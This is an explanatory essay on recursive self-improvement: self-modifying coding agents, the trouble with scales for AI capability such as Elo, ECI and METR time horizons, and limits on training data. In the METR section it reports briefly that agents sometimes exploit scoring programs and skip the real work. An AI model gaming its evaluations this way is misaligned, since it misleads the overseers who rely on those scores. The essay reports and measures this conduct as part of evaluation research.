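Three almost identical programs, given the same computing power, produced something trivial, something useless and something worth learning. This is good evidence against the claim that a closed process cannot create anything to learn. It also shows that computing power alone is not enough, because an AI working in isolation would have to find computations that resemble rule 54 rather than rule 30.

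How much a learner gains also depends on how the data are presented. In another experiment, language models studied a large collection of chess games. Some saw the moves first and then the final position, while others saw the position first and had to work out the moves. Both groups received the same information, but the second task was harder and led the models to extract more structure, apparently because they needed a better understanding of the board. The difference disappeared when the models had little computing power.

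Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, regardless of whether that structure is useful for a particular task. It is therefore not a measure of intelligence. Their simpler way of estimating it, from how quickly a model's errors fall during training, typically gives values several times higher than their more rigorous method. They have proved only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which is a very slow rate, whereas experiments suggest that some natural data contain much more.

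### Systems that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could change any part of itself, including the part that decides on changes. This "Gödel machine" makes a change only after proving that it will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Even the benefit of giving a programming assistant an extra testing tool depends on details of the language model inside it.

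Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with trial and error. They began with a simple coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent could rewrite this software, often called a scaffold or harness, but the model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. In each round, the system picked an earlier agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined its failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The system then gave the new version a coding test and, if it could still edit code, added it to an archive of possible parents.

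After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python software, up from 20.0% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents invented better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs, and a form of peer review. Versions of the experiment without self-modification, or without the archive, did worse.

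These gains do not violate Mahoney's limit, because the system received outside information. The language model brought knowledge from human writing, and the tests supplied new information in every round. Mahoney would not have called this recursive self-improvement, since he excluded selection by an outside test that the agent did not choose. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An agent can learn to use its stored history better, but replaying that history adds no independent information, so an account of its progress must include the source of the test results.

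Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, rewrites algorithms instead of its own scaffold. According to the encyclopedia article *Recursive self-improvement*, a language model repeatedly alters or combines candidate algorithms, and an automatic scoring function selects the best ones for the next round. DeepMind reported, according to the blog post *Open with a number*, that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution in 20% of the open mathematical problems tested and recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It also made one piece of code used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

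That last result creates a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, but the loop is weak. Halving the training time would take 69 successive gains of 1%, each from fixing a different inefficiency. Faster training also doesn't guarantee a model that is better at finding the next improvement.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on how such systems choose and carry out their changes. The agent with the best test score does not always produce the best descendants, and a group at KAUST, a Saudi university, developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine to address this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that it rates an agent by its whole "clade", a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the group proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this rating would be enough to imitate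 Schmidhuber's ideal machine. A real system has to estimate the value from the descendants it has already tested. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that compares how different agents handled the same task before it decides what to alter. Earlier agents usually learned from one of their own recent failures.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a machine can improve the way it improves itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turned test results into instructions for the next change. The hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. This matters outside programming, because getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

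Hyperagents matched the earlier system's gains on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. They gave themselves a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. The researchers then moved hyperagents trained on reviewing and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still good at producing improved agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from their procedure for making changes, not from skills learned on the old tasks. This is evidence that a machine can get better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues add that it does not establish self-accelerating improvement, because they used fixed language models, fixed tests and a limited number of rounds.

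| System | What changed | What judged the changes | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | weights of the neural network | results of finished games | rules and learning algorithm |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's scaffold | coding benchmarks | language model, choice of parents and the procedure for proposing changes |
| AlphaEvolve | algorithms, including code used to train Gemini | an automatic score for each problem | scoring functions |
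| Hyperagents | scaffold and the procedure for changing it | benchmarks in four fields | language model, tests and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |

### What bootstrapping needs

A machine that raises its own ability needs a trustworthy test of improvement to choose which changes to keep. A beginner can see who won a chess game between two masters, which refutes the claim, included in Mahoney's list of objections, that an agent able to test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. But few abilities can be tested as clearly as chess. Yampolskiy notes that no general method can establish whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being intelligent, and that a change may make a program better at chess but worse at poker. Faults that a test misses can also build up over generations until the system misjudges its own successors.

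The machine also needs either new information from the world or a task whose results it can check by itself. This need is central to the sceptical argument that the critic Eryk Salvaggio makes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, and argues that recent gains come mainly from coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers. They could do the engineering, but they didn't make good use of feedback or give up approaches that were clearly failing. Salvaggio's argument is more persuasive than the one from Kolmogorov complexity because it concerns the quality of the test used to check results. AlphaZero had a good test, but research projects often lack one. However,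 the argument describes a weakness of current systems that future ones may not share.

Even with a perfect test, checking takes computing power. The Darwin Gödel Machine first gave each new agent only ten tasks, because running the full benchmark on every agent would have taken too much of it. Zhang and colleagues left training new language models to future work because it would have needed far more computation than changing a scaffold.

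Finally, the gains have to carry over to the next round. A program that makes itself faster once and then has nothing left to change, like the compiler in Yampolskiy's example, does not bootstrap. Hyperagents did carry over a better procedure for making changes, but they ran on the same language model throughout. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle in which the model and its harness improve together. In such a cycle, the next round starts from a higher level if the new model has learned to do without tools what the old one could do only with them. Otherwise, the machine has to keep the old tools or find them again.

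## Whether intelligence has a unit that can double

A claim that machine intelligence doubles every two years needs a meaning for "twice as intelligent". Moore's law does not have this problem, because transistors can be counted. On some scales, though, doubling the number does not double the quantity it measures. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius scale sets its zero at an arbitrary point, the freezing point of water. Statisticians call Celsius an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal differences, so a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. Kelvin is a ratio scale because its zero is absolute zero, and doubling is meaningful only on a ratio scale.

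Many measures of ability are weaker than either and only rank performers. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that every current measure of AI has this weakness when read as a measure of general capability.

### Chess ratings

Felten's chess analogy, in his posts for Princeton CITP, rested on a graph of the Elo ratings of chess programs, which rose in a nearly straight line from the 1980s to 2018 despite exponential growth in computing power. Elo ratings predict results from the gap between two players. If A's rating is d points higher than B's, then

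A's expected points / B's expected points = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 100 Elo points gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or 64% of the game points. A lead of 400 gives 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1. The rating is therefore a logarithmic measure of the odds, and some of Felten's readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential improvement.

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten defined "ExpElo" as the exponential of the Elo rating. It predicts exactly the same game results as Elo, but from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. By his figures, programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year. ExpElo doubles with every 120 Elo points, so it had doubled every 2.4 years, nearly the pace of Moore's law. Over 30 years, the same improvement in play amounts to a gain of 1,500 Elo points or a 5,600-fold rise in ExpElo.

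Felten still thought Elo was the natural choice. Arpad Elo proposed it long before the current AI debate, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 points wide. These classes show that the scale is convenient for classifying people, but not that each class represents the same increase in skill. A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that only the order of the players is real and that any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably right for chess, but said other tasks have an obvious measure, such as the error rate of an image-recognition program.

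The error rate has the same problem. Suppose a program's errors fall from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1% in successive years. Its error rate halves every year, but its accuracy rises by four points, then two, then one, so progress appears to be slowing. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten added a third curve, for the program's value. If people use either a human or the program, depending on which makes fewer errors, the program is worth nothing until it overtakes the human. Its value then jumps and soon levels off near the value of perfect answers.

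Every scale, however, has a ceiling. Felten imagined a player who errs on 1% of moves in games of fifty moves. She plays about half her games flawlessly, so she would take at least a quarter of the points from a perfect opponent, which puts her within 200 Elo points of perfection. One estimate put perfect play at about 3600 Elo, and AlphaZero was already near 3500. The forum essay notes that today's best engines draw with each other so reliably that tournament organisers start their games from lopsided positions to find out which is stronger.

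### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A chess program has opponents, but a language model mostly faces tests, and each test is useful only for a while. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

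score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The slope α measures how sharply a benchmark separates models. With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% if its capability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method.

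The fit is equally good wherever the zero is set and whatever the size of the unit. In the paper, WinoGrande, an easy language benchmark, has difficulty 0, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, a score of 167.

Nobody can therefore say how long the ECI takes to double, because the same benchmark results give different answers on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that the best score so far rose by 0.55 units a year, or roughly 15 points on the public scale. At that pace, doubling GPT-5's score would take ten years on the public scale and less than five on the paper's own. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 20, the doubling would take 16 months.

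Differences between scores might still be meaningful, as differences between Celsius temperatures are. Epoch AI says that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum essay disputes even this, because whether two jumps count as equal depends on the S-shaped curve σ, which the modellers chose. Other curves fit about as well and would space the models differently. Changing the curve alone would hardly alter the overall picture, but the method also assumes that the same curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

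A single number also hides how unevenly a model performs across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software benchmark than its overall score predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a single line from less to more intelligent. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar from people. Even so, the single score predicts most results well enough to be useful, which would be hard to explain if models had no general ability.

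### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures them in units that already have a true zero. It gives agents tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of the tasks it also pays skilled professionals to do the same work against the clock. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it turns the results into one figure per agent. It fits a curve that predicts success from the time t that a task takes a person:

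chance of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the human completion time at which an agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can run. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that affected values like these. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, all much shorter than the two years of Moore's law.

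The measurements are least reliable for the latest models. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates also depend on the mix of tasks. When METR changed the suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, so the change alone made progress since 2023 look faster.

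Agents sometimes get a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The more often a model cheats, the more its horizon depends on these decisions. According to Metavert, METR has no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of 2026.

A 50% chance of success is also too low for much real work. METR also calculates horizons at 80% success, and Mythos Preview's is about three hours. The two horizons would have the same doubling time if they always differed by the same factor, and METR expects their trends to be similar. But Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 2.5 times as long as Opus 4.5's, while its 80% horizon was only 1.4 times as long. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the faster trend, suspected measurement noise in the 50%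 figure.

Finally, the minutes depend on who is timed and on which tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the subject and the human group used for comparison. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors, who come to each task with little background.

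### The same progress as a line and as an explosion

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the frontier rises 15 points a year, the horizon therefore doubles every four months. The table starts from an ECI of 150 and, for simplicity, a horizon of one hour.

| Years elapsed | ECI | Time horizon | Transistors under Moore's law |
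|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour | 1 |
| 1 | 165 | 8 hours | 1.4 |
| 2 | 180 | 64 hours | 2 |
| 4 | 210 | 4,096 hours (about two working years) | 4 |

The ECI rises linearly while the time horizon grows exponentially, although both measure the same models. In the two years it takes transistor counts to double, the time horizon doubles six times and the ECI gains 30 points. The ECI's growth can't be called faster or slower than Moore's law because points have no doubling time.

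Ho and colleagues tested the link directly by fitting time horizon = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58), with the horizon in minutes, which accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. At their rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, again doubling about every four months. But the fit uses only models from 2025 and earlier. The futurist Ramez Naam used the 5-point rule to project an 80% horizon of about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. He contrasted this with OpenAI's records of its own research work up to July 2026, in which its models reached 80% success without help only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The tasks and models differ, so the gap doesn't refute the rule, but it does show that a horizon on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the horizon on another.

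The data fit either the line or the curve as a description of ability. Measuring in minutes has the advantage that employers pay for labour by the hour. But if minutes are taken literally as amounts of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The forum essay suggests that the exponential comes from the way people work. As a problem gets harder for someone, the time it takes them grows exponentially, so a mathematics student might need weeks for something a professor does in an hour. On that account, the logarithm of the horizon tracks ability better, and the curve becomes a line again. This fits studies of how long people take over tests, but it is still an interpretation.

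The relation between intelligence and computing power is ambiguous in the same way. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute" has grown about tenfold a year through better hardware (1.5-fold), more spending (2.5-fold) and more efficient algorithms (3-fold). They write that capabilities would grow exponentially if they rose in proportion to effective compute, but linearly if each new gain needed exponentially more of it. They consider it impossible to say definitively which is the case.

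Part of this uncertainty is about the world, but part of it is only about the scale. Ho and colleagues found that, among models built with the same algorithms and data, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b, with k ≈ 0.168

Anyone can relabel the same models using a different increasing function of C. The table shows how a tenfold rise in training compute changes the new labels.

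| Measure of intelligence | Effect of ten times the compute | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| C | adds 0.39 units | intelligence lags far behind computing |
| time horizon, e^(3.69 · C − 4.58) | 4.2 times as much | it grows exponentially, but more slowly |
| e^(C/k) | 10 times as much | it keeps pace exactly |
| e^(2C/k) | 100 times as much | it outruns computing |

This table includes three of the four views about machine intelligence, and no experiment could show which is right until someone gave a reason to prefer one measure. The numbers are rough. The value of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families.

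### A formal definition

Mathematics might supply the missing reason if it could say what intelligence is. The best-known attempt is the "universal intelligence" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. They define an agent's intelligence as its performance in every environment that a computer program could describe, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

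Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all environments, and each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

This measure looks like a ratio scale, since an agent that never earns any reward scores 0 and one score can be twice another. But its scores have a ceiling. Suppose there were just two environments, with complexities of one and two bits and so weights of 1/2 and 1/4. An agent with expected rewards of 0.4 and 0.8 would score 0.4, and a better agent with expected rewards of 0.8 in both would score 0.6, which is 1.5 times as much. Perfect performance would score only 0.75, so neither agent could double its score. The full measure has a ceiling for the same reason, so it could never follow Moore's law for long, however much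 machines improved.

The ratio also depends on the programming language that defines complexity. If another language swapped the two weights, the agents would score 0.5 and 0.6, and the better one would be only 1.2 times as intelligent. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Someone also has to decide what counts as twice the reward, which raises the original question again. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the theory to describe the far end of the range of machine intelligence, but they use compute and benchmarks to discuss how fast machines might move along it.

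### Comparisons that survive a change of scale

Relabelling the scale doesn't change which of two models is better, when some model first reached a given level, or how many months one developer lags behind another. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within 0.2 units of one another, which is about four months of progress at the usual rate, and the lag in months would be the same on any scale.

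Whether progress is faster than it was is a harder case. A change of zero or unit makes no difference, so the ECI can show that one year brought twice the gain of another. A logarithm or exponential does make a difference over long periods, since steady progress in points is accelerating progress in minutes. A sudden change of pace is more robust. Let f be any smooth increasing function that turns C into a new scale. Then

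speed on the new scale = f′(C) · speed on the old scale

C is the same just before and just after the change, so f′(C) is also the same and cancels when one speed is divided by the other. So if the speed of progress suddenly doubles on one smooth scale, it doubles on all of them.

There is some evidence that progress accelerated in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. However, their test also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration in the ECI and 40% faster growth in METR's time horizon from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models, which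 improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures that showed it draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers had concentrated their training.

The forum essay objects that the scales may not be smooth at that point. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones and favour the multi-step reasoning that the new models were built for. METR's suite also switches from very short software actions to longer tasks, and models passed that switch at about the same time. Steady progress could then appear to speed up on both scales, and their agreement would not be independent confirmation of an acceleration. The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, has no such switch and showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests a different reason for that result, which is that WeirdML's strict limits of five attempts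 and no outside tools keep reasoning models from using what they learned in training. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the apparent acceleration, which is too little to show which explanation is right.

The money or compute needed for a fixed level of ability is also a measure that can meaningfully double or halve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, the cost halves every six months, and work costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 after ten years. This halving time can fairly be compared with the two-year doubling time in Moore's law, but only for work that AI can already do.

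## Whether more stored data makes machines more intelligent

The world's storage capacity has historically doubled about every three years, but language models learn mainly from text, which fills very little of it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they revised in 2024, estimated how much text the indexed web holds, meaning the pages that search engines cover. They combined the number of pages in Google's index, the plain text on an average page and the roughly four bytes of text in a token:

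250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion tokens, or about 2 quadrillion bytes. The world's storage capacity in 2007 was already more than 100,000 times that.

### From stored bytes to usable text

Much of the web's text repeats other text or is too poor to learn from. Repeated text can also make a model worse. In experiments for *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents always made up a tenth of the training text, and only the number of repeats varied. At the most harmful number of repeats, the largest model did no better than one trained with two thirds of the compute and no repeats.

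Villalobos and colleagues concluded from earlier filtering experiments that developers can train models on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the models much worse.

| Source | Tokens, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 trillion |
| Video | 1,350 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion |
| Images | 300 trillion |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion |
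| Indexed web after filtering | about 50 to 200 trillion |
| Training text of Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion |

This supply grows slowly. By one count, Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, and Villalobos and colleagues assumed growth of between 0% and 10% a year. Some of the new text comes from AI. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a detection program on a sample of English-language pages and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of those collected in July 2026. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that pages with a detectable date are not a random sample of the web. The program flagged only about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, so false alarms can't explain the rise.

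### What one doubling of data buys

Training teaches a language model to predict the next token. Its prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a scaling law to the results. When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph, they found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected fit is:

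L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2,085.43 / D^0.3658

N is the number of adjustable numbers (parameters) in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every next word. The second is the error added when the model is too small, and the third is the error added when there is too little data. The first row gives the formula's figures for Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann's team built with 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens.

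| Case | Unavoidable error | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Same model, twice the data | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0583 | 1.9570 |
| Same model, unlimited data | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0 | 1.8987 |

Doubling the data shrinks the data term by 22% but lowers the loss by less than 1%. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.1%. Halving the data term requires 6.6 times as much text. If usable text grew as fast as stored information did between 1986 and 2007, that increase would take about nine years.

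A small fall in loss can still bring a noticeable gain in ability. Developers get the most from a compute budget by enlarging the model and the data together, and doubling both takes four times the compute. That increase corresponds to about five months of progress at the frontier, according to Ho and colleagues' rough fit between compute and capability.

The coefficient 2,085 is uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293, but the exponent is known much more precisely. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a formula of the same form accounts for about 99% of the variation in loss across several newer sets of training runs, though a modified formula usually predicted runs outside the fitted range with less error.

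### When the text was supposed to run out

Under the scaling law, the best amount of data grows with the square root of training compute, so a fivefold rise in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much text. Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. Demand growing that fast soon overtakes a nearly constant supply, and in the first version of the forecast, from 2022, high-quality text ran out in 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that by the 2024 revision, developers had learned to make better use of the text they had, sometimes by training on it several times. Villalobos and colleagues now expected training sets to match the usable stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Training smaller models on extra text, which makes them cheaper to run, would bring the date forward by about a year.

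A larger stock of text would not delay its exhaustion by much. Private messages and social media might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but at the historical rate of growth this would add only a year and a half. Using them would also seriously invade people's privacy. Paying people to write doesn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

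Some prominent figures think the text has already run out. Elon Musk has claimed that AI companies have exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes both and rejects this account, pointing out that nearly all recent models learned from the public web. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because by 2024 the developers of some of the largest models no longer published the size of their training sets. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), published in China's *Science and Technology Daily* in October, still gave 2026 to 2032 as the likely period for the text to run out.

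Good text has become harder to get. According to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026), about 79% of large news sites block the programs that collect text for AI companies. News Corp has announced licensing deals worth about $400 million, and Reddit receives about $60 million a year. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (July 2026) reports that AI companies have also been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. Other AI companies buy finished training sets. 姚 describes how Snorkel AI, which used to sell labelling tools, now has experts set the standards for a dataset and uses software to produce most of it.

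These purchases show that developers value good text enough to pay for it. But the best ECI score kept rising from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, during the period when a shortage might have begun.

### Using the same text again

The cheapest substitute for new text is another pass over the old. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023 that each repeat is worth a little less than the last. If U is the amount of unique text and R the number of extra passes, the equivalent amount of fresh text is:

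D′ = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. D′ can never exceed (1 + R*) times U, and estimates of 1 + R* range from 3 to 15. If it is 15, four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, but a hundred passes are worth no more than 15.

The formula doesn't account for repetition making a model worse. A model that sees the same text too often memorises it and predicts other text less well, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes and found that each further pass harmed the model more than the one before, especially in large models with little text. They added a penalty for this to the scaling law. They then used each of three formulas to predict the best model for the same 500 million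 tokens and the same compute, and trained the models predicted. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula used to plan the run | Parameters | Passes over the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaling law | 0.7 billion | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

A developer who is short of text but not of compute therefore does better with a larger model and fewer passes over the text. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's internal numbers small, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) also cites evidence that combining the predictions of several models keeps scarce text useful well past the point where ordinary training overfits.

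### Text written by machines

OpenAI's models produced about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. If models learned as well from that text as from human text, the shortage of training text would be over.

In a 2024 Nature paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when model-written text replaces human text altogether. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. According to *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, the models' output drifted from the original text within a few generations and became rambling, which is called model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, because a model's output underrepresents them and the next model has even fewer to learn from.

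Chance alone can remove a rare case from the training data. Suppose one document in a hundred mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from only 100 documents written by the model before it. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the 100 mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it.

The experiment tests an extreme policy, since a developer can keep the human text and add to it. A simple model shows how much this helps. Let each generation estimate a single number from a batch of data produced by the previous generation, with a random error of typical size 1. If each generation uses only the newest batch, the errors pile up, and after n generations the expected squared error is n. If it averages all the batches so far, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data and shifts the estimate by only 1/n of its error. The expected squared error is then:

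1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This never exceeds 1.65, however long the process continues. Real language models are far more complicated, but Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing human and synthetic text limited the damage. Collapse is therefore a good reason to keep archives of human writing, but it doesn't show that synthetic text is useless.

Developers now often ask a model to rewrite human documents, which keeps the output tied to a real source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) calls this grounding essential. The most careful test is in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* by Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who included the compute spent on rewriting in the total compute. They began with a fixed set of 5 billion tokens. For each model, they first trained a rewriter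 of the same size on the same text. The rewriter then turned documents into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations.

Models trained only on the original text began to overfit after three passes. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, training on a mixture of original text and rewrites beat the best result from training on the original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes to 71% with enough for 24. On question answering, however, the original text alone was better for compute budgets of up to six passes.

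The rewriters learned to follow instructions by training on 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten, so a little knowledge may have come from that model. Most of the gain probably came from presenting the same information in forms that are easier to learn from. This agrees with Finzi and colleagues' finding that computation can create structure for a model to learn.

In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues had plenty of human text and mixed in rewrites by a separate model. When rewrites made up 32% of the training data, their largest model, with 22 billion parameters, had an error of 0.983 bits per byte on general web text, compared with 1.061 for the same compute spent on human text alone. It also beat the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. A model can therefore surpass the one that prepared its data. The gains on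 code and mathematics were much larger, but the rewriter had been trained on better material in those subjects, so part of its knowledge was new to the model trained on its rewrites.

### Tasks with answers a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs no text to imitate. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. AlphaZero learned this way, and the method also works for language models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model had first learned from a large amount of human text, which reinforcement learning supplemented but did not replace.

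A model can make an almost endless number of attempts at tasks with checkable answers, but each attempt yields little information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average result carries 0.08 bits. An attempt can run to thousands of tokens, so a developer who replaces text with reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of data but needs more computing power.

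Genewein and colleagues think training a model on its own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly. Villalobos and colleagues found it less clear whether synthetic data would be as useful outside mathematics, programming and games, because answers in other fields are harder to verify.

### How much people learn from

A person who heard or read 150 words a minute for 12 hours a day would take in about 790 million words in 20 years, or about a billion tokens. Even by this generous estimate, Llama 3 was trained on 15,000 times as much text.

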